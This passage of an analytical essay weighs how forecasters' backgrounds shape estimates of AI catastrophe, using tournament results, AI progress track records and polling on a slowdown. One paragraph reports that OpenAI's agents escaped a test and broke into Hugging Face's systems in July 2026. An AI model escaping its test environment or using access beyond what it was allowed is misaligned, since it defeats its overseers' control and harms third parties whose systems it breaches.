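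Later work produced more encouraging results. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes an experiment that Becker published with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola in 2017. They recruited 1,360 people online and asked them to estimate things like the number of sweets in a jar. Each participant answered three times. Some were placed in networks of 40 people and saw the average of their contacts' answers between rounds. In some networks everyone had the same number of contacts, while in others one randomly chosen person had far more than anyone else. A control group saw no one else's answers.

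| Network | Change in error of the mean | Change in error of the median |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally connected | −10% | −12% |
| One central person, who pulled the group towards the truth | −43% | −48% |
| One central person, who pulled the group away from the truth | +19% | +32% |
| No contact with others | No significant change | No significant change |

In the equal networks, the average individual's error fell by 23%. The groups improved because people who started out more accurate changed their answers less, and so had more influence on the others. However, the spread of answers shrank by 43%, while the error of the mean answer fell by only 10%. An observer who saw only the final answers could easily have overestimated how much the group had learned.

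The improvement in the group's average may not be reliable. In Becker's second experiment, on financial forecasts, individuals again became more accurate but the group's average didn't. He suggests that Lorenz and colleagues' groups may have been too small to show an improvement, and that his second experiment may have missed one because financial forecasts are so noisy.

Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, identifies centralisation, the degree to which a few people dominate a network, as the key network property for a crowd's accuracy. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) instead emphasises the opinions people start with, using a model that reproduces earlier experimental results. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, combine the two ideas in a reanalysis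 of four experiments with 2,885 people in total. They found that equal influence worked better when first estimates were spread symmetrically. When a few estimates were extremely high, concentrating influence in one person worked better because it limited their effect on the average.

Concentrated influence may not be an advantage in estimating the risk of AI catastrophe, even though those estimates have this kind of tail of high answers. Almaatouq and colleagues assume that anyone is equally likely to be the central person, so that person is unlikely to hold an extreme view. But in the AI debate, people can become prominent because their views are extreme, as Eliezer Yudkowsky's and Yann LeCun's are in opposite directions.

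Becker's result also depended on accurate people sticking to their estimates. The sceptics in the 2023 debate project stuck to theirs too, but nobody can check whether they did so because they were right.

### Sceptics and superforecasters

Superforecasters' errors may be correlated too, since many of them reason from past cases and discuss forecasts with one another. Their good record doesn't rule this out, because the correlation could be low on the questions behind that record and high on extinction from AI. On an election or a trade dispute, one superforecaster may have read the local press and another the polling data, so their mistakes can cancel out. On extinction from AI, they have no past cases to look up and may all assume that the world changes slowly.

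The 2022 tournament had 89 superforecasters and 32 AI experts. If the correlation was 0.3 in both groups, the superforecasters were worth about 3.2 independent forecasters and the AI experts about 3.1, so the superforecasters' greater number is little reason to favour their lower estimate. The median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. At least one of those medians was wrong by a factor of 2.8 or more, since even an answer midway between them on a logarithmic scale would be that far from both.

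Sceptical AI researchers may share errors for other reasons. They attend the same conferences, often depend on the same companies for money, and may remember the same false alarms about earlier AI systems. Thousands of them have answered surveys, but if their errors had a correlation of 0.1, 2,778 respondents would provide only about as much evidence as ten independent ones.

### Measuring the correlation

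No published study appears to have measured r for estimates of AI catastrophe, so the values above are only illustrations. Researchers can't estimate r from a single question, because an error that everyone shares doesn't change the spread of answers. They would need the same people's forecasts on many questions whose answers are now known, so they could check whether pairs of forecasters tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions.

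Forecasters' errors can be correlated because of bad luck as well as shared backgrounds. If an event with a 10% chance happens, every good forecaster will seem to have made the same mistake. Researchers could allow for this by comparing the correlation in errors between pairs of forecasters from the same community with that between pairs from different communities. Luck affects both kinds of pair equally, so any extra correlation within a community must come from what its members have in common.

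The LEAP panel suits such a comparison because its members have answered the same questions about AI since 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute records their employers and any ties to effective altruism. The result would apply to near-term progress. The correlation could be higher for forecasts of catastrophe, where forecasters get no feedback to correct them.

An experiment could measure anchoring on the catastrophe question. Organisers could randomly show half of the respondents a published estimate of 2% and the other half one of 20%. If the two halves then gave medians of 4% and 8%, a tenfold difference in the estimates shown would have produced a twofold difference in the answers. On a logarithmic scale, respondents would have given the published figure about 30% of the weight. If they gave the same weight to a single famous estimate outside the experiment, and their own views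 were otherwise independent and as reliable as that estimate, the correlation between their errors would be about 0.16. At that correlation, 100 experts would provide about as much evidence as six independent ones.

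## Which groups have forecast AI best so far

Nobody can yet score estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, but the outcomes of many shorter-range AI forecasts are now known. Most forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve, and superforecasters and the public did so more than AI experts. It is much less clear what this implies about anyone's estimate of catastrophe.

### The first answers from the 2022 tournament

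By mid-2025, 38 questions from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had answers. Four were about AI's performance on the International Mathematical Olympiad and three benchmarks (standard sets of problems for comparing systems). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had given to the result AI achieved on each test.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
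|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results surprised both groups, but they surprised the superforecasters more. All four happened largely because language models improved faster than expected. Counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts by only about 2.5 to 1, so an observer who had trusted both groups equally should now be 72% confident that the experts understood AI progress better. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, and the observer should be 98% confident.

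Judging forecasts only on things AI achieved also favors anyone who expects a lot to happen. A forecaster who gave every possible breakthrough a 90% chance would beat both groups in the table. Over all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and energy, the experts' advantage disappeared. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

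The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. People who study a technology may tend to expect a lot of it, and this optimism can be mistaken for insight when the technology does well.

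Individual participants in both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but they failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. The Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A cautious forecaster will do well on such questions without knowing much about the subject.

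Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. But superforecasters and experts were wrong in the same direction on AI, and the median could not remove that shared error.

An earlier test, run by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, gave a similar result. Superforecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated AI progress the most, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026).

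Forecasters haven't always underestimated AI progress, though. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked AI researchers' 2016 forecasts of 32 milestones and judged them "just right" overall. An analyst at Open Philanthropy studied a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus and found that participants underestimated progress on benchmarks but showed no clear bias across all the questions combined.

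### Early results in mathematics

In 2025 the median expert on the LEAP panel expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might take a mathematics PhD student several days. The median member of the public expected 50%. AI had reached 94% by September 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

FrontierMath has several tiers of difficulty, so a score on one set of tiers can't be compared with a forecast for another. Murphy and colleagues counted the benchmark as saturated when AI scored at least 90% on Tiers 1–3, which leave out the hardest problems. Todd doesn't say which tiers his 94% covers, but he compares it with his own answer to LEAP's question, so he is probably using the same ones. If so, AI passed 90% more than three years before the 2030 deadline, which only 23% of LEAP's experts had expected it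 to meet.

LEAP also asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, in a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) dates to August and September 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the problems by 2040. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

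Even if the solution is confirmed, the median expert's 60% forecast was not a bad one, since it made a solution within fifteen years more likely than not. The experts may have been wrong about the timing, but that can only be checked against forecasts for earlier dates. Todd had put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7%, which he now calls "woefully off".

AI researchers expected a longer wait than LEAP's experts did. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Technical expertise in AI evidently didn't make people expect such a result sooner. However, the question didn't mention AI merely helping mathematicians, and that omission might have made the date later.

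### Todd's comparison of the groups

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and ranked the groups that made them. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. The table shows some of the forecasts he used.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
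| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd's own forecast, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software tasks AI completes 80% of the time, in hours of human work | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

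Todd has a stake in the result. He co-founded the careers service 80,000 Hours, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and writes a newsletter on the subject. He is also a member of LEAP, so he is assessing his own forecasts along with his colleagues', though he does publish the ones he got wrong.

Todd's choice of questions matters more than his motives. He picked the forecasts after he knew the outcomes and concentrated on benchmarks, mathematics and revenue, where change was fast. He does mention that most forecasters, including him, rightly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. But he didn't ask every group the same questions and apply one scoring rule, as the 2022 tournament did, so his ranking of company leaders against panel members is only a rough judgement.

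Prominent people fare worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). It lists five predictions whose deadlines had passed by September 2026, and only one, about an Olympiad gold medal, had come true. The misses include predictions by Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code, by Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and by Geoffrey Hinton that AI would make radiologists obsolete. However, five predictions is a very small sample, and the site picks the most attention-grabbing ones it can find.

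The two verdicts are compatible. Todd suggests that things company leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. A prediction that comes true a year late counts as a miss under the ledger's rules but as only a small error by Todd's standard.

Some of the boldest forecasts appear in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI begins to automate its own development, and they have been too fast on some measures and too slow on others. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. But they had expected the largest AI company to have annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*,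 called the extent to which AI was speeding up AI research "very unexpected" and estimated that this speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario.

### A worried group that did well

A survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, gives a better view of people who fear AI. It recruited 421 forecasters for 2025, mainly through the site's newsletter and social media. Three quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that machines able to outperform humans at every task would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only 38% of AI researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance.

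These forecasters predicted benchmark scores well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. They were also nearly right about a test of AI research skills. They forecast 88% on a test of fixing software, where the actual score was 80.9%, and 62% on a test of hacking, where it was 82%. Todd's forecast of 32% for FrontierMath at the end of 2026 was higher than most LEAP members' forecasts, though they made theirs several months later.

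Forecasters who shared a worry about AI did not exaggerate its progress in 2025, though that worry might be expected to make them do so. They may have been right partly because they followed AI closely, and they had to look only a year ahead. Epoch AI points out that benchmarks also gave them better data to extrapolate than most real-world effects did.

Within this group, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. They did slightly worse, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. If expecting an early arrival showed a deeper understanding of AI, their forecasts should have been more accurate.

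### Superforecasters have changed their forecasts

In spring 2026 LEAP's members updated their forecasts of how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale. Superforecasters raised theirs by an average of 0.39 points, experts by 0.20 and the public by 0.07. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median superforecaster now expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert and nine years earlier than the public.

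Superforecasters also predicted the fastest progress on a question about their own work: when AI would beat a superforecaster baseline on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill. They expected this by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several models were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026.

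Superforecasters' habit of expecting little change therefore doesn't seem fixed. They revise their views when evidence arrives, as their reputation suggests. Revising works for benchmarks, where new results arrive every month, but it would be less useful for a catastrophe that came with little warning.

### From foreseeing progress to judging danger

Some people treat the record on AI progress as a reason to trust those who warn of disaster. Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, urges readers to keep an open mind about a community whose concern with AI he doubted in 2015. He now works for Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of that community. Turned into an argument about probabilities, the case has three premises:

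1. Faster AI progress makes catastrophe more likely.
2. People who foresaw fast progress understand AI better than those who didn't.
3. People who understand AI better also judge its dangers better, so their estimates deserve more weight.

Most forecasters accept that faster AI progress adds to the danger. The LEAP experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is 2.5 times as high when they assume rapid progress to 2030. That gap is much smaller than the one between the two sides in the 2023 debate project, whose initial medians differed by a factor of 250.

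People who expect faster AI progress don't always expect worse results. In the spring 2026 survey, 70% of superforecasters thought AI's effect on the United States over 20 years would be positive, compared with 58% of experts, even though superforecasters expected some abilities to arrive sooner. Someone can expect a positive effect and still worry about a small chance of disaster, so these answers are only indirect evidence of what each group thinks about catastrophe.

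It is harder to show that people who foresaw fast progress understand AI better, because they may have extended a trend that happened to continue. Todd says he underestimated progress mostly because he was unsure whether the faster pace that began in 2024 would last, and he often forecast a rate midway between the old trend and the new one. Someone who extended the new trend would have forecast better than he did without knowing more about how AI works.

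Some successful forecasters will also have been lucky. Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted AI's breakthroughs in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt seems to have been right, but anyone looking back can find a bold prediction that came true, so a fair test would score all of a person's forecasts, including the forgotten ones. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu examines a prominent sceptic's predictions and recalls that his own 2022 review of well-known futurists found both their predictions and their reasoning generally wrong.

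Even real insight into AI's abilities might not extend to its dangers. Suppose Ana thinks rapid progress has a 60% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 20% chance of causing catastrophe. Ben puts these chances at 20% and 1%. Both think slower progress is safe, so their overall estimates of catastrophe are 12% and 0.2%. An observer who trusts them equally would average these to about 6%.

If progress is rapid, Ana's estimate becomes 20% and Ben's becomes 1%. The observer's average rises to 10.5% even if they still trust Ana and Ben equally about danger. Ana had given rapid progress a 60% chance and Ben had given it 20%, so her forecast of the pace was three times as good as his. If the observer then trusts her three times as much about danger too, the average rises to about 15%. The news about AI justifies the increase to 10.5%. The further increase to about 15% is justified only if skill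 at forecasting progress carries over to forecasting danger, and the observer can't learn that from the pace of progress.

Skill at forecasting benchmark scores would have done little to resolve the disagreement in the 2023 project. Both sides expected AI to outperform people in nearly every economically relevant field by 2100, but they disagreed widely about whether it would intentionally cause human extinction. Benchmark scores are weak evidence of what goals an AI system will have or how well people will control it.

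### Does accuracy predict a person's risk estimate?

The 2022 tournament is the most direct test, because the same people forecast both near-term questions and existential risks. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 near-term questions and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Before most outcomes were known, skill at predicting other participants' answers seemed to be a sign of accuracy, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who were good at this gave lower risk estimates.

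This result doesn't prove that skill is irrelevant. With at most 169 participants, a correlation weaker than about 0.15 would usually go undetected, and the 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI, measure each person's skill imprecisely. A study limited to AI questions might find a link in either direction, but the present evidence doesn't show that better forecasters favor high or low estimates of risk.

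Forecasting skill is often specific to a subject. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, notes that exceptional ability in one field doesn't necessarily transfer to another. Very small probabilities are also hard to forecast. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was asked. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, told 80,000 Hours in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

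Some people have been right about AI capabilities and wrong about harm. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote a detailed scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds that its technical forecasts mostly held up. Chatbots, AI agents and models that write out their reasoning all arrived roughly as he described. But he expected a surge of AI propaganda, an internet split along ideological lines, and AI that changed people's political views. Kokotajlo now says he was "probably just wrong" about persuasion.

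Nardo, a member of the AI safety community, describes its record outside technology as generally worse. Technical progress tends to follow smooth trends, while harm also depends on how governments, companies and the public respond. An expert may correctly predict that AI will be able to write persuasive propaganda but be wrong about whether people will believe it.

Worried forecasters have also made the opposite mistake. In 2025, OpenAI raised its risk rating from "medium" to "high" for its models' potential to help create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The AI Digest's respondents had given this only a 30% chance. Epoch AI attributes the low forecast mainly to respondents underestimating how much AI could help people without specialist training. The rating reflects what the models can do, so the change doesn't show that anyone was harmed. The same respondents overestimated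 public concern about technology, expecting 2% of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

### Which errors are documented

Superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did, and this is the best-documented difference in error between groups. In the 2022 tournament they gave the four AI results less than half the probability that experts did, on the same questions and at about the same time. This could be because generalists rely too heavily on past rates of change, but it could equally be because they knew less about AI. By 2026 superforecasters had caught up with experts or overtaken them on several measures, so correcting their current forecasts for the old error could make those forecasts less accurate.

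AI experts made the same mistake to a smaller degree, though AI researchers seem to have made it badly on mathematics. Company leaders have tended to set deadlines too early. The evidence that specialists overestimated propaganda and persuasion is weaker, because it comes mainly from one author's scenario.

No resolved forecast shows that AI risk specialists overestimate the chance of catastrophe or that superforecasters underestimate it. Questions that resolve by 2030 may not help much to settle this. In 2022 superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but only on the technology's arrival. Forecasts of harm are more relevant, but LEAP's superforecasters and experts gave similar chances of a smaller AI-driven disaster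 by 2050, so if one happens, the result will favour the superforecasters by only 70 to 62.

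## How background affects judgements of which policies are possible

Forecasters have often predicted AI's abilities better than society's response to them, and an estimate of the probability of catastrophe depends on both. A technical expert who puts that probability at 10% has also guessed, perhaps without noticing, what governments, companies and voters will do about the danger, which is a subject the expert may never have studied.

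### The political forecast inside the estimate

Suppose an expert thinks the probability of catastrophe is 10% without effective regulation and 2% with it. If *q* is the chance of effective regulation, then:

overall probability = *q* × 2% + (1 − *q*) × 10%

An expert who gives regulation a 20% chance arrives at a total risk of 8.4%, while a colleague who agrees completely about the technology but gives regulation a 70% chance arrives at 4.4%. A survey would record only the two totals, so a reader could easily mistake the gap for a disagreement about AI.

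But political judgement can explain only some of the disagreement about risk. The total stays between 2% and 10% whatever the value of *q*, so these two people can differ by at most a factor of five. In the 2023 debate project, the two sides' medians initially differed by a factor of 250, so the two sides must have disagreed about much more than politics.

Experts' estimates can differ more if policy makes a bigger difference to the risk. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a race between a leader and a follower in AI. In its baseline, racing ends in global catastrophe 80% of the time, and a two-year pause that both sides respect reduces this to 6.7%. If the alternative to such a pause is racing, the overall probability of catastrophe is about 65% for someone who gives the pause a 20% chance of happening and about 29% for someone who gives it a 70% chance. A pause by the leader alone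 leaves the risk at 29% even with the best timing. The results depend heavily on how long the fastest period of AI progress would last at full speed. If it lasted 36 months instead of 18, a two-year mutual pause would leave a 26.1% chance of catastrophe.

Experts' estimates can change in response to politics. Political and public reactions to AI accounted for half of the reduced estimates among the worried participants in the 2023 project. Marcus Williams's 70% assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so it can't fairly be compared with an estimate that allows for both. Organisers can also tell experts which policies to assume, as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* did with a scenario of "pragmatic mitigations".

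Experts may agree on the chance of regulation and still disagree about the circumstances in which it would happen. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, the probability of catastrophe is 18% without regulation and 3.6% with it. If it is easy, the figures are 2% and 0.4%. When regulation has a 45% chance in either case, the overall probability of catastrophe is 6.4%. Suppose instead that early accidents make regulation 80% likely if AI is hard to control, while it is only 10% likely if AI is easy to control. The overall chance of regulation is still 45%, but the probability of catastrophe falls to about 4.2%, because regulation is more likely in the case where it reduces the risk most.

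Many people who work on foreign policy expect governments to act this way. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts about AI in 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that more than 70% saw a serious accident as the most likely trigger for change. This is reassuring only if the world can survive the first serious accident.

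### Who is an expert on feasibility

In 2002 the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguished contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about the field competently without being able to do the work. Collins had spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves but had never done an experiment in the field. In a later test, physicists could not reliably tell his written answers from a fellow physicist's.

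By this standard, the contributory experts on whether a slowdown is possible are people who have negotiated treaties, drafted laws or enforced export controls. AI researchers and officials who spend a lot of time together may acquire interactional expertise in each other's fields. Nobody has contributory expertise in the whole task, because no government has negotiated an international slowdown of AI. In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), one expert says that a slowdown could be even harder to achieve than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

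People with political experience are mostly pessimistic. Only 5% of CFR's respondents expected regulators, courts and other domestic institutions to keep up with AI, and more than 80% expected a patchwork of rules. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), another US think tank, surveyed national security practitioners from late April 2026. IST's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports that 47% had worked in the defence department and 36% in the State Department. According to *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, also from IST, 61% thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe had reached or passed the limit at which they would stop pushing for US leadership in AI. One respondent still expected safety to come second to rapid development.

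These groups have narrow backgrounds of their own. Someone who has spent a career on rivalry with China may see that rivalry as a harder constraint on policy than a trade negotiator or a campaign manager would. Experience doesn't guarantee good forecasts either. In a study that ran for about two decades, Philip Tetlock found that political experts' forecasts were barely better than chance and worse than simple extrapolation. Superforecasters built their reputation on political questions, so their record is a better reason to trust their forecasts of whether a government will pass a law than their forecasts of whether AI will kill everyone.

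The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had briefly led the White House science office, raised a broader objection in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in 2023. They argued that technical work alone can't make AI safe, because AI's dangers depend on how systems interact with people and institutions. They also argued that no group of experts, and certainly not technologists alone, should decide which risks count and whose values AI should serve.

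Lazar and Nelson wrote mainly about research priorities and who has the right to set them. Their point about priorities also applies to probability estimates, because people who study only the models miss part of what would cause or prevent a disaster. Their point about who sets them concerns legitimacy, so it would hold even if technologists' forecasts were perfect. Critics quoted by Scientific American object instead that effective altruists' concern with speculative futures distracts from regulating discrimination and violations of privacy and labour rights today.

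People who think technical knowledge should lead can reply that a law will fail if nobody can enforce it, and that engineers are best placed to judge whether anyone can. In 2024, for example, Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued that governments can regulate advanced AI through its chips, because inspectors can detect and count them and only a few firms make the best ones. Technical analysis can also make a policy look less feasible. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a mutual pause in which the time needed to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to under six after two years, which would leave inspectors less time to expose a cheat.

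This reply is convincing about enforcement. It gives engineers no special insight into whether Beijing or Washington would admit the inspectors.

### What risk experts said about a slowdown in 2022 and 2023

In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that humanity could not simply decide against building artificial general intelligence, because the chips were everywhere and knowledge of the methods kept spreading. If the leading developer held back, he argued, others would soon reach the same point.

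That December, Katja Grace of AI Impacts published *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She had the impression that people worried about extinction had mostly dismissed or ignored the idea of actively slowing AI. She thought some of them were too quick to assume that obstacles were insurmountable, and pointed out that societies had held back other technologies. In the 1970s, for instance, genetic engineers agreed to a moratorium on some of their own experiments. Grace belonged to the community she was criticising, so its shared background had not led all its members to the same view.

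In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which it asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk signed it, but the leading companies carried on. Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought the proposed pause was too little, and in *Time* he called for an indefinite worldwide shutdown. He was still not optimistic about politics, but he thought a shutdown was necessary even if it was unlikely.

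Holden Karnofsky took a middle position that October. He expected much broader agreement on pausing if AI reached specified levels of danger than on pausing immediately.

These are the views of a few prominent writers. Nobody appears to have surveyed risk specialists at the time about whether a slowdown was politically possible, so Grace's impression is the best evidence of what they generally thought. People who doubted it was possible also cited rival developers and foreign governments more than voters.

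### Calls for a slowdown from inside the companies

By 2026 some of the leading doubters had changed their position, at least in public. At that year's World Economic Forum, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said they would favour slower development, though they worried that an international agreement might not be feasible (*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, 2026). In June Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the most advanced AI (Transformer, *The best AI bill yet may not get far*). In July the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, proposed delaying AI far more capable than humans until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

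That same month, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach led OpenAI to pause its model training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, until then a leading advocate of acceleration, said the world might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

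In late July employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that eventually had 1,171 signatures. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that once AI automates AI research, its abilities might grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

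Yudkowsky had given much the same diagnosis four years earlier, but he saw the difficulty of coordination as a reason for despair, while the signatories treated it as a problem that governments could work on. They also asked for less than the 2023 letter had. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* points out that they called only for the ability to choose a pause later, not for a pause now. This makes Karnofsky's forecast look good, since the conditional request attracted people who might never have signed an immediate one.

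The signatures don't show what the average employee thinks, because people chose whether to sign, and signing carried little risk for staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, which had officially endorsed the statement. Still, a sceptic in 2022 who thought nobody inside the leading companies would support a slowdown would have been clearly wrong.

### Whether technical experts misjudged the public

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, and they already did before the events of 2026. In the summer of 2023 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, found that 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development and 8% to speed it up. People who had dismissed a slowdown because they thought the public would never support it were therefore wrong about this within months of Grace's essay.

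Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a newer poll by the Associated Press and NORC. A second poll, by Data for Progress, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, two progressive members of Congress. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that the bill would halt advanced AI development until a new regulator had set safety rules, and permanently ban superintelligent systems.

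| Poll | Slower or stricter | Opposite view |
|---|---|---|
| AIPI, 2023 | 72% prefer to slow AI development | 8% prefer to speed it up |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | 64% say AI is developing too fast | 8% say too slowly |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | 68% support the Sanders–Casar bill | 25% oppose it |

Support crosses party lines but is uneven. In the AP-NORC poll, about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. In the other poll, 63% of Republicans supported the bill.

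Poll results depend heavily on the choices offered. In AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), majorities of 1,007 likely voters, when given a choice, preferred mandatory safety standards to either a ban or no rules. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development without stopping it. The 68% who supported the Sanders–Casar bill may therefore include many people who would choose a milder policy if offered one.

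People can also want a slowdown without accepting the risk experts' argument for one. About 80% of adults told AP-NORC that it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about as many said the same of protecting workers. In the earlier poll, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI, which suggests that much of the support for a slowdown comes from concerns about jobs and other everyday matters. A risk expert who correctly believed that few voters feared extinction could therefore have been wrong to conclude that few would support slowing down.

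Technical experts can overestimate public concern as well as underestimate it. The worried forecasters in the AI Digest's survey overestimated how many Americans would call technology the country's most important problem. People can easily make either mistake if they confuse how many voters hold an opinion with how much those voters care about it. A politician may face no consequences for ignoring a large majority that cares little about the issue.

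### Whether support has become policy

No US law yet slows the development of the most advanced AI. President Donald Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage. A Treasury official explained the administration's position in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026): "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." 67% of adults disapprove of how Trump has handled AI, and slightly fewer than half of Americans told AP-NORC that competing with China on AI was highly important. But Trump could veto a bill to slow AI development, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him.

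China has not welcomed the idea either, and called the companies' proposal a "Cold War tactic" (TechRadar, *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*). CFR's respondents thought an agreement between the United States and China was the most likely route to binding rules, but Brandt and Segal call the prospects for one dim. Connor Martin, who used to help run the US government's reviews of foreign investment, also thinks the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely (Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*).

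The US government has acted in other ways. In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary scheme for testing advanced models and giving the government early access to them. On 12 June his administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the models went offline entirely for several weeks, and that the government then forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers.

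Yudkowsky's pessimism about coordination has held up better than any assumption that the public or the industry would resist a slowdown. Governments have not agreed to slow AI, but one government that officially opposes a slowdown has restricted several leading models. Someone who gave effective regulation a very low chance in 2022 might reasonably raise that estimate a little. In the two-branch example, raising it from 20% to 30% would lower the estimated chance of catastrophe only from 8.4% to 7.6%.

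### Forecasts of government restrictions

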